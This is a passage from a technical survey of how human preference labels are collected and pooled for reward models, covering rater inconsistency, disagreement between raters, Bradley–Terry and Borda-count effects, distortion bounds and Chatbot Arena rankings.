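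Ghafouri and colleagues found near-repeats using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers. The lists for texts with similar meanings have a similarity close to 1. They required a similarity of at least 0.90 in PRISM and 0.70 in PluriHarms, where no closer matches existed. They called a pair inconsistent if the same rater's scores for the two texts differed by 15 points or more, which is about one standard deviation of the differences between a rater's own scores.

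By this criterion, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, each scored by 90 to 100 people.

### Opinions that form when someone asks

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on two older ideas to explain why raters might contradict themselves. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues correlated only weakly. He inferred that many had no opinion and had answered more or less at random. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. Later survey research found that the pattern of answers changes greatly when a questionnaire offers "I don't know" as an option.

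The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have *constructed preferences*, meaning they have no ranking of the options in memory and build one when asked, using whichever considerations come to mind. How a question is asked can then change the answer. People sometimes choose A over B but give B the higher score when they rate each separately. They also respond differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10% mortality rate.

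A rater who would choose A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that developers can reasonably train on it. A non-attitude reflects no underlying preference, so they would discard it or give it less weight. In a retest, however, both appear as a changed label and count as occasion noise. To distinguish them, Ghafouri and colleagues had to consider what the rater was judging.

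### The 44 identical cases

Ghafouri and colleagues did this for the clearest repeats in PRISM. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical messages, but only 65 of those also had identical answers, and 44 of those had answers from the same model. In about half of the 136 pairs, the two answers differed at least slightly, so the rater may have liked one better. In the 44 cases with the same message, answer and model, the scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with a mean of 35. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these 44 cases into four categories.

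| Category | Cases | Mean difference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 | An ordinary reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | 31.0 | An answer that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | 22.0 | An answer agreeing with a remark about people who lead insurrections, scored 63 and 85 |

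These cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent. The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of the 44 inconsistent cases, not 57% of all labels. Estimating how often raters contradict themselves on identical items would also require counting the identical items that they scored alike. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't provide base rates.

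The categories also depend heavily on the judgement of Ghafouri and colleagues, who called a case a non-attitude mainly when they could not imagine anyone having a preference about the content. They put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in this category, along with seven of the eight factual cases and none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative and other tasks. This strong pattern follows largely from how they assigned the categories, although they take it as evidence that the categories are meaningful.

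The pattern also fits poorly with the researchers' main concern, that people lack real preferences on questions of value. Only four of the 44 cases involved such questions, and the researchers classed three of these as constructed preferences and one as genuine. The non-attitudes they found concern whether "Hi there!" is a good reply to "Hello", and developers lose little by not knowing what people think about that.

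Another problem with treating these cases as retests is that raters saw two answers from one model at every later turn of a PRISM conversation, and a model sometimes produces the same text twice. In one of the 44 cases, a rater thanked the model for its advice, and the model replied that it was happy to have given tips on investing. She scored one copy of this reply 100 and the other 50. She is much more likely to have seen both copies at the same turn than to have had exactly the same exchange in two conversations. If so, her opinion did not change over time, and she may have scored one copy and ignored the other.

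Four of the nine examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50. If the slider started in the middle, it would record a score of about 50 when the rater never touched it. This explanation is speculative, and it can't fully explain the greeting example. No turn shows more than two answers from the same model, so the three scores in that example must come from at least two turns.

### Which pairs count as inconsistent

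Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to 56.4% of the similar pairs she rated. They infer that inconsistency is routine and not confined to a few bad raters. But they report a pooled rate of only 19.9%. The median can be higher than the pooled rate if a few consistent raters supplied most of the pairs, but the paper's appendix suggests a different explanation.

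In a robustness check there, the same threshold of 0.90 produces 43,933 PRISM pairs instead of 683, and 54.9% of them are inconsistent. A median of 56.4% fits this larger pool, as does the mean difference of 23.7 points that the paper reports for PRISM. For the 683 pairs to have that mean, the 136 inconsistent ones would have to differ by around 60 points on average, whereas the 44 identical cases differed by 35.

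The larger pool probably consists mostly of different answers to the same message. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a separate analysis of PRISM, covers 7,978 conversations with at least two rated opening answers. Four opening answers make six pairs, so these conversations would give up to about 48,000 pairs. The median gap between a rater's highest and lowest scores in them was 52 points. The rate of inconsistency also stays between 54% and 55% as the similarity threshold for messages rises from 0.60 to 1.00. One would expect it to fall if differences between the messages caused the inconsistency.

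If this reading is right, most of the "conflicting" scores behind the 56.4% come from raters expressing a preference for one answer over another, as Kirk and colleagues had asked them to.

The 240 inconsistent pairs of ratings in PluriHarms have a similar problem. One researcher compared the two requests in each of the seven request pairs and judged them equivalent in three. In the other four, the researcher judged one request more harmful, for example because it concerned younger children or asked for more graphic detail. A rater who scores the more harmful request much higher is doing the task well, but her pair of ratings still counts as inconsistent. According to the detailed breakdown, this applies to about 106 of the 240.

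Ghafouri and colleagues also give a narrower count that avoids this problem. It includes 47 pairs of equivalent requests that differ by more than 30 points, and 31 other pairs that differ by more than 15 points in the wrong direction. Together these are 11.6% of the 673 pairs. The pairs of equivalent requests are more informative than the others.

| Requests judged equivalent | Mean score, first wording | Mean score, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
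|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to find security weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The requests about the app are the paper's best evidence that individual labels are unstable. The two average scores differ by about a point, but more than a fifth of the raters changed their scores by over 30 points, and one rater's score fell from 93 to 12.

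The reactor requests are harder to interpret. One rater scored them 100 and 0, which Ghafouri and colleagues treat as a striking example of a constructed preference. But the raters as a group also scored the first wording 15 points higher. The second wording refers to maximizing the reactor's power output, which may sound more like ordinary engineering. The raters may have overreacted to the phrasing or noticed a real difference that the researcher had dismissed.

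### Consistency and harshness

To find out whether inconsistency affects the final verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues also sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated the variance of each rater's scores within each theme. They divided this by the variance expected among the same number of that rater's scores picked at random. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary about as much within a theme as across the whole dataset.

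Raters with lower ratios gave higher harm scores (correlation −0.65). The half with the lower ratios scored requests 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are more permissive, so their inconsistency biases the average instead of cancelling out.

But this ratio doesn't measure whether raters repeat their scores. Requests on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and Li and colleagues built PluriHarms to cover the full range. Suppose one rater gives a low score to a question about preventing self-injury and a high score to a request for methods, while another gives 95 to anything that mentions self-injury. The first rater will usually have the higher ratio and so appear less consistent, even if she would give the same scores next week. Harsh raters may have lower ratios than permissive raters because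 they judge the topic rather than the particular request.

The scale's upper limit may also explain part of the correlation, because a rater who gives most requests on a theme nearly 100 has little room to vary her ratings. Dividing by her overall variance removes some of this effect, but may not remove all of it.

For example, suppose a lenient rater scores five requests on a grave theme 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and five on a mild theme 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Her ratio is 0.38 for both themes. A second rater sees the requests the same way but scores everything 30 points higher, up to the limit of 100. His scores on the grave theme are 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100, and his ratio there falls to 0.17. On the mild theme it rises to 0.53, because the limit reduces his overall variance but not his variance on that theme. His average ratio is therefore almost the same as hers. The limit would produce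 a negative correlation only if enough themes had scores crowded near 100. Repeating the analysis without those themes would show how much the limit affects the correlation.

The paper's best-known result depends on the same ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. They repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the dividing line. When they drew only from the half of raters with low ratios, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests, or 11%. When they drew only from the half with high ratios, it changed for 11 requests. The published 18.6% appears to combine both counts (28 of 150), but only the 17 changes reflect the removal of inconsistent raters.

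Removing half of the raters would probably change some verdicts, whatever the reason for removing them. By design, nearly two-thirds of the requests came from the middle of the harm range, and one half of the raters scored 13 points higher than the other. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many of the 17 changes go beyond the number expected from a smaller pool. A changed verdict is also not necessarily a better one, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering would improve a reward model.

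### Inattention and averaging

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not account for most of these inconsistencies, because they persist among raters who passed attention checks and scored clear-cut items consistently. They add that inconsistency varies with the wording and the type of content, which carelessness alone would not explain.

This is a partial answer. PluriHarms had already excluded eight people who failed any of three attention checks, so the remaining raters were not clicking at random. But someone can pass three checks and still lose concentration during an hour of rating 150 requests. For the greeting in PRISM, a lapse in concentration is at least as good an explanation as the lack of an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the four cases they call measurement artifacts to confusion or inattention.

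Collecting more labels does not remove errors that lean in one direction, as Ghafouri and colleagues correctly reply to the objection that errors average out. Their main evidence for such a lean is the link between high ratios and permissive scores, which has the weaknesses described above. The reactor requests are a better example, because averaging the scores of 91 raters still left a 15-point difference between the two wordings. If the wordings are equivalent, that difference is an error, and adding raters would only measure it more precisely. For the app requests, by contrast, the individual changes were large but almost completely cancelled out.

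They also think a more elaborate statistical model of rater error could not handle all this, because a non-attitude, a constructed preference and a misread question need different remedies, and a single error term would not distinguish them. This is a good reason to find out which kind of error is present, but it doesn't show that the existing data are enough to do so.

### Retests by design

A small planned retest is better evidence that labels are unstable than the accidental repeats are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. A model wrote one answer with access to personal information about them and the other without it. Three days later, ten of these people judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

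The raters preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They chose it again in 34 of 46 comparisons (73.9%) when they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers considered the slight preferences too inconsistent and used only the strong ones to test their reward model.

Suppose a rater has a lasting preference, but each of her labels independently has a one-in-five chance of going against it. If she labels the same item twice, her labels will match when both follow her preference or both go against it, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A predictor that always followed her lasting preference would still agree with only 80% of her labels. The same calculation gives an error rate of about 15% for strong preferences and 29% for slight ones.

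These error rates are rough. Raters could also answer "about the same", and a preference followed by a tie counted as a change, so some of the 24 changes may not have been reversals. The sample is also small. Even if we treat the 75 comparisons as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate of repeated choices runs from about 57% to 79%, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Still, the raters failed to repeat about a third of their choices, even though they were judging answers to their own questions, where one would expect them to have opinions.

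Other tasks give more stable results. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, where raters judged how similar two responses were, every repeated score was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. Judging similarity may be easier than deciding which answer is better. When the two responses were identical, raters gave the maximum score in 46 of 48 judgements. The standard was also more lenient, because one point is a quarter of the distance from 1 to 5, and the equivalent change on a 100-point scale would count as inconsistent under the 15-point criterion. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves suggest accepting a one-point change on five-point scales. Rates of inconsistency from different studies are therefore hard to compare without also comparing their criteria.

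Research on emotions provides a different kind of evidence that raters' departures from the average can be stable. For *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026), 72 people each imagined themselves in 30 situations and rated each one on 17 scales, such as how pleasant it was or how much effort it required. Agreement between them was modest. The mean of about 3.7 raters had a reliability of 0.441, which by the Spearman–Brown formula implies about 0.18 for one rater. When the researchers randomly split each person's situations in half, the differences between people in one half correlated at 0.66 with the differences in the other.

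So a good deal of the disagreement came from differences between people that lasted at least as long as the task. But nobody rated the same situation twice, so the correlation doesn't show whether a person would rate a particular situation the same way next week. It compares a person's general tendencies across different situations, such as a habit of finding things effortful, and averaging over many situations makes these tendencies look more stable than any single rating.

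### Steady misreadings and the cost of checking

Even a perfect retest result would not rule out that a rater misread the criterion the same way both times. Rater C, the psychiatrist who gave 92% of the answers a 2 for boundaries, would probably pass a retest on that factor whether the 2s came from a clinical conviction or a misreading of the rubric. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters. They also recommend checking whether items work differently across groups of raters, which can reveal that the groups understood a question differently.

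Retests are cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of the items in a project with 10,000 labels at $0.50 each would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They advise separating an item from its repeat by at least 20 other items, preferably showing the two in different sessions, and giving each rater at least 15 to 20 repeats.

Twenty repeats per rater would give a good estimate of a large pool's consistency, but only a rough one of each person's. A rater who would repeat 68% of her choices in the long run could easily repeat 50% or 85% in a set of twenty. Developers who used such a test to dismiss raters would lose some who are at least as consistent as the ones they kept.

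## What a reward model learns from pooled preference labels

When a reward model learns from pooled choices, how much is lost depends on how often raters disagree about the same pair of responses and whether they disagree because they are careless or because they want different things.

### Agreement in the early projects

Disagreement between raters was a problem from the start. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) notes that its comparisons had no unambiguous right answer, especially when the two outputs were similar, and that low agreement made it harder for the labelling company to check its workers. It also warns that evaluating a model with the same raters who trained it shows only that the model has fitted those raters.

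In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they chose about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked outputs, wrote answers to delicate prompts and listed the groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive topics. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own. This favours people who already judge as the researchers do, so the contractors probably disagree with each other less than users would.

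Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to choose their raters, who agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, from the same agencies but not screened, agreed 77.3% of the time. These figures show no sign that screening raised agreement, although the two groups may not have judged the same outputs. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one person label most comparisons. They acknowledge that more labels per comparison could have revealed where the raters disagreed.

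They also divided the raters into five groups, trained reward models on the labels of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on, so what they learned carried over to new raters from the same team.

A model that makes the same prediction for everyone can't match every label when raters disagree, and the 72.6% agreement rate isn't enough to determine how close 69.6% is to the best possible result. If every pair divided the raters in the same proportion, 72.6% agreement would mean splits of about 84 to 16, and a model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right about 84% of the time. If the raters were unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, the best possible model would be right only 72.6% of the time.

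In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They did not filter raters by agreement, and their researchers agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time, which is a kappa of about 0.26 if chance agreement was 50%. They collected helpfulness and harmlessness labels in separate tasks. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of label did much worse than chance on the other, because the most helpful answer to a dangerous request is often the most harmful.

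Raters may also find it easier to agree when they judge each quality separately. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters agreed on 69.0% of comparisons when they judged helpfulness alone and 66.5% when they judged safety alone, but on only 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. Some raters presumably saw the same strengths and weaknesses in the responses but weighed them differently.

### Agreement through filtering

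*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports much higher agreement for a public dataset that NVIDIA built. About 1,000 raters scored responses on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large differences more heavily than small ones. For helpfulness, it rose from 0.465 to 0.706 and finally to 0.791.

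Part of the increase may reflect better labelling, because the researchers clarified how the guidelines applied to unusual cases. But they also removed a lot of disagreement. When the first three raters differed by more than two points, two more people scored the response, and the dataset includes only the three labels that agreed best. The labelling company dropped raters who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, the researchers discarded about 10% of the samples because the remaining labels still differed by more than two points. Altogether, the dataset excludes about half of all the labels.

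Such filtering raises kappa whatever the cause of the disagreement. Even if five people scored a response at random, the three closest scores would agree better than chance. Wang and colleagues recognize that raters may differ because of personal preference rather than misunderstanding, and they chose the two-point limit as a compromise. Their reward model led a public benchmark in June 2024, so the filtered labels were useful. However, each question in that benchmark has one designated better response, so the benchmark could not show whether the model had lost minority views.

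Developers of leading models have disclosed much less. Wang and colleagues noted in 2024 that Meta had reported only the number of comparisons behind Llama 2, over a million, and had given few details about the 10 million samples behind Llama 3. In 2025, OpenAI published agreement figures for clinicians who judged sensitive conversations, but these concern evaluation rather than the labels that trained a reward model. Open datasets can hide disagreement too. HelpSteer2 and a similar dataset, MultiPref, originally included only combined labels.

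### Why raters choose different responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained and released the individual labels behind both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and could call one response slightly or significantly better, or call them tied. For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues restored the pairs that the original filtering had removed, and derived each rater's preference from the difference between the rater's scores for the two responses.

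The weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 figure is much lower than 0.791 partly because it includes the discarded labels, and partly because it measures agreement on the difference between two responses' scores, which is often small, rather than on each score.

Zhang and colleagues call a pair *diverging* if raters preferred different responses, unless every label was a tie or a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were diverging. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one rater found the first response significantly better and at least one found the second significantly better.

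To find out why, the researchers studied 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more pairs from each dataset, and a pair could have more than one cause.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
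| Taste, as in poems and stories | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| One response refuses, the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Whether the AI is able to do the task | 4% | 4% |

In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response has 356 words and the other has 53. A rater who wants a list of considerations and a rater who wants a quick answer can both judge carefully and choose different responses.

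Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than rater error. The number of diverging pairs does not establish this. If four raters shared a preference but each independently chose the wrong response 12% of the time, they would still split on 40% of pairs. The categories are better evidence, but they describe how two responses differ, and the researchers had to infer why the raters disagreed. For example, a rater who doesn't care about length may choose at random between a long answer and a short one. The researchers also agreed only moderately on the classifications, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

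Disagreement is harder to attribute to carelessness when some raters significantly prefer one response and others significantly prefer the other. But in the small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated only about three-quarters of their "much better" choices after three days, so even strong disagreement probably includes some noise.

### What the Bradley–Terry model fits

The Bradley–Terry model turns the rewards of two responses, r_A and r_B, into the probability that a rater will choose A over B:

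P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the two responses have equal rewards, the model predicts a 50% chance that the rater chooses A. The chance rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. During training, the loss for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice, so a confident wrong prediction produces a large loss. Training adjusts the rewards to minimize the total loss.

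Suppose 100 raters compare A and B. Sixty prefer A by 1 unit of value each, forty prefer B by 5 units each, and everyone chooses the response she prefers. If p is the predicted probability of choosing A, the total loss is

−60 ln(p) − 40 ln(1 − p)

This is smallest at p = 0.6, the share of raters who chose A, so the fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 in favour of A. But on average, B is worth (40 × 5 − 60 × 1)/100 = 1.4 units more to the raters.

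The model has correctly learned that 60% of raters prefer A. It can't learn how strong each rater's preference is, because the choices don't record that. If developers take a majority vote before training, they also discard the 60% figure, and the model learns only that A won.

Choices give some information about strength of preference if people with weak preferences sometimes choose the option they like less. Suppose each rater's choices follow their own Bradley–Terry model. Those who prefer A by 1 unit now choose it 73% of the time, and those who prefer B by 5 units choose B 99% of the time. A receives about 44% of all the choices, so the fitted reward favours B by 0.24. The direction is now right, but the gap is much smaller than the raters' average preference for B, which is 1.4 units.

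This depends on people wavering because they care little. Tired or inattentive raters also waver, so their labels count for less even if they care a lot. It also depends on how much people waver. If every preference in the example were twice as strong, the sixty would choose A 88% of the time, and A would again win, with 53% of all choices.

### Reward models on divided pairs

In the example, the model fits the split for one pair that 100 people have judged. A real reward model must score responses that nobody has labelled, so it has to predict from the text how raters would divide. To test whether reward models can do this, Zhang and colleagues trained them on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either combined labels or every individual label, and evaluated them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. If the models correctly predicted which pairs divide raters, they would give the two responses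 in those pairs similar rewards.

Zhang and colleagues report that the gaps on diverging pairs were similar to those on pairs where the raters agreed, even in models trained on every label. The results are less clear for one model, which predicted combined HelpSteer2 scores directly. Its average gap was 1.57 points where raters agreed on a preference, 0.86 where most of them called a tie, and 1.22 on diverging pairs, about halfway between. Yet the gap was larger, at 1.34, on the diverging pairs that divided raters most, those with significant preferences on both sides.

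The researchers also checked whether a small gap could warn of strong disagreement. They calculated how often a randomly chosen pair that strongly divided raters would have a smaller gap than another randomly chosen pair. The models that gave each response a single score, including two large published reward models, were right between 40% and 49% of the time, while guessing would be right half the time. This may be because qualities that win majorities, such as more detail, often divide raters too.

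### Why pooled training amounts to a Borda count

With more than two responses, pooled training can reverse a majority's preference. Suppose 60 raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 rank them B, C, A. Then 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%. The fitted Bradley–Terry model gives B a reward 0.31 higher than A's, so it predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although 60% actually prefer A.

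C changes the result even though nobody ranks it first. Without C, the model would fit the 60% exactly and put A ahead. Adding C means the model has to fit three percentages using one reward per response, and no set of rewards can match all three.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this is a general pattern. Pooled Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. Borda count is also an old voting rule in which a candidate earns points for its position on each ballot.

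The proof assumes unlimited data, response pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give each response any reward. It also adds a small penalty on large rewards so that a best solution always exists. Real training meets these conditions only roughly. MultiPref, for example, has about two pairs of responses per prompt, and a reward model has to generalize from one prompt to another. The theorem is therefore a better guide to the goal of training than to the result for a particular chatbot.

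Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a response's Borda count is its average percentile, meaning the share of alternatives that a rater ranks below it, averaged over raters. If one rater finds a response slightly better than the alternatives and another finds it vastly better, it can have the same percentile for both. Strong preferences therefore count for less than they would in an average of the values raters assign to the response.

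Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college in the United States. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a subsidy for low-income students. The poorer minority may need this information to be able to afford college. A chatbot trained on pooled choices learns to leave it out, although including it would have the higher average value.

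If raters' departures from the average value of a response are random, independent from one response to the next and equally spread for all responses, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value under mild further conditions. Ordinary occasion noise may come close to this pattern. The Pell Grant example does not, because raters' departures from the average are much larger for one response than for the other.

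Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from pooled comparisons can rank responses by their average value for every population of raters, even with unlimited data. Scores contain more information than comparisons, and ordinary least-squares regression on them does recover the average, but the developer has to assume that a difference of 5 points means the same to every rater. Raters could also exaggerate their scores to gain influence. They can misreport their preferences under a Borda count too, but they can't make a single choice count more than once.

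The average isn't always the better target either. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving more weight to extreme preferences would help the students who need the grant, but could be dangerous if it let a few people with extreme views steer the model.

### How much value pooled training can lose

A wrong ranking does little harm if the responses are almost equally good. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, therefore study how much value users can lose. They define a training method's *distortion* as the highest average value any model could give users, divided by the average value the trained model gives them, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the highest possible average value.

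They assume that each user assigns every response a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses according to her own Bradley–Terry model. The parameter β determines how consistently users choose the response they value more. At β = 5, a user who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 chooses the first 99.3% of the time.

Suppose, at β = 5, that 20% of users value response A at 1 and all other responses at 0, while 80% value A at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses A. The majority prefers the other responses only slightly, so it still chooses A 38% of the time. Overall, A wins 50% of its comparisons, as does every other response. The pooled choices therefore don't distinguish A from the others, even though its average value is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08. A method that picks among many such responses will usually miss A and deliver 40% of the possible value.

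Using this kind of population, Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For β = 5 this is 2.53. The limit remains however many users take part, because the missing information was never in their choices.

If nothing restricts how far training can change the model, RLHF has the same distortion as Borda count, which is higher than the limit but at most its square (6.4 for β = 5). In practice, developers add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. With such a restriction, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

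The example behind the exponential result again has three responses, A, B and C. Raters mostly compare A and B with C, a popular response that the original model almost never produces. Most users like A a little and B not at all, while a tiny minority loves B. Because of that minority, B beats C slightly more often than A does, so B gets a higher reward than A, although A is worth far more on average. Training can't move the model far enough to produce C, so the model ends up producing B.

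Gölz and colleagues find that Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that doesn't assign rewards, always achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a model whose responses would win at least half of the comparisons against those of any other permitted model. In their example, that would rule out a model that always gives B, since most users prefer A.

These figures are worst-case guarantees and don't measure how much value any real chatbot loses. The exponential result also depends on raters comparing responses very different from those the original model tends to produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses come from the original model, as they often do.

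### Predicting a spread of scores

A reward model could at least indicate when raters are likely to disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose one that predicts a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. One version predicts a mean and a variance. The probability that a rater prefers one response to another then depends on the gap between the means divided by the combined spread of the two distributions, so a close vote can result from either similar means or a wide range of opinion. The other version assigns a probability to each of several score levels.

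They tested both versions on Anthropic's data, without telling the models which labels were about helpfulness and which about harmlessness. They then calculated the share of variation in predicted scores that came from differences between responses, which corresponds to the reliability of a single rater. In the first version, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two together. The drop shows that the model's predictions reflected the conflict between the two instructions. The second version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, which are lower but in the same order, so the order of the figures is more trustworthy than their size.

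The predicted spread can also make a reward model more cautious. The researchers collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. For each prompt, they paired a harmful answer with a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined labels scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. When the researchers scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted distribution, that rate fell to 20.3% in the first version and 13.4% in the second. Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons fell by about two percentage points, from 68.2%.

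In that experiment the disagreement came from two different sets of instructions. Disagreement among people who answer the same question is harder to detect. When Zhang and colleagues trained the mean-and-variance version on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, it predicted only 53% of individual preferences on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, while ordinary Bradley–Terry models predicted 65–68%.

Zhang and colleagues obtained better results by also training on ties and on how strongly raters preferred a response. The table shows why these labels help, using two invented groups of raters in which the difference between a rater's scores for A and B follows a normal distribution. As in Zhang and colleagues' model, a difference of less than 0.5 counts as a tie and one of at least 1.5 as a significant preference.

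| | Group with similar opinions | Group with varied opinions |
|---|---|---|
| A's average lead | 0.25 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the difference | 1 | 4 |
| Choose A if ties are not allowed | 60% | 60% |
| Call it a tie | 37% | 10% |
| Find A significantly better | 11% | 45% |
| Find B significantly better | 4% | 27% |

Plain choices between A and B would look the same in both groups. Ties and strong preferences distinguish the groups, but developers often discard this information. For instance, *ResponseRank* (2025) ignores ties in its experiments with MultiPref, where they make up 26% of the labels.

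With the extra labels, the improved model predicted preferences as accurately as ordinary reward models. It ranked a strongly divided pair above another pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and a version that predicted the distribution of HelpSteer2 scores reached 65%. These results are better than guessing, but a developer who used either version to find divisive pairs would still miss many and wrongly flag many others.

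Siththaranjan and colleagues deliberately use one framework for both differences between people and random errors in judgement, so even a perfect prediction of the spread would not show its cause.

A separate score distribution for each response also leaves out who gave which score. Suppose half of the raters give response A a 5 and half give it a 1, and response B gets the same split. Everyone is indifferent between the responses if the same people like both, but everyone has a strong preference if those who like A dislike B. Asking raters to compare A and B directly would distinguish these cases, since they would report ties in the first and split in the second. But it would not show whether the people who prefer A also agree with each other on the next prompt. Developers need to know this to tell whether the raters form lasting camps or divide differently each time.

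To find out, developers must record which labels came from the same person. In the example where 20% of users love A, developers can't detect that minority from one comparison per user. But suppose each user compares A with each of two other responses, and her second choice depends only on her values, not on her first choice. About 31% of users would choose A both times, compared with 25% if everyone valued A the same as the other responses. A method that linked each user's choices could detect the devoted minority, which can't be detected from any number of pooled choices.

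## Individual and overall rankings of AI systems in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare language models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them or for a tie. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to all visitors' votes, which gives each language model a score that determines its overall rank. One dataset from 2023 also records which votes came from the same person, so researchers can compare individual users' rankings with the overall one.

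Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, compared individual users' rankings of AI models with the overall ranking. The dataset covers 20 models and 13,383 users, but only 115 users had voted at least 25 times. These 115 had each written an average of 59 different prompts, ranging from 25 to 380. The researchers ranked the models from each user's votes alone, once with the Bradley–Terry model and once with Elo, a rating method from chess. They calculated the rank correlation between each personal ranking and the overall ranking, leaving out models the user had never judged. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

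| | Elo | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation with the overall ranking | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | 0.39 to 0.48 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Lowest and highest user | −0.32 and 0.90 | −0.55 and 0.75 |
| Users below 0.5 | 70% | 94% |
| Users with a statistically significant correlation | 43% | 10% |

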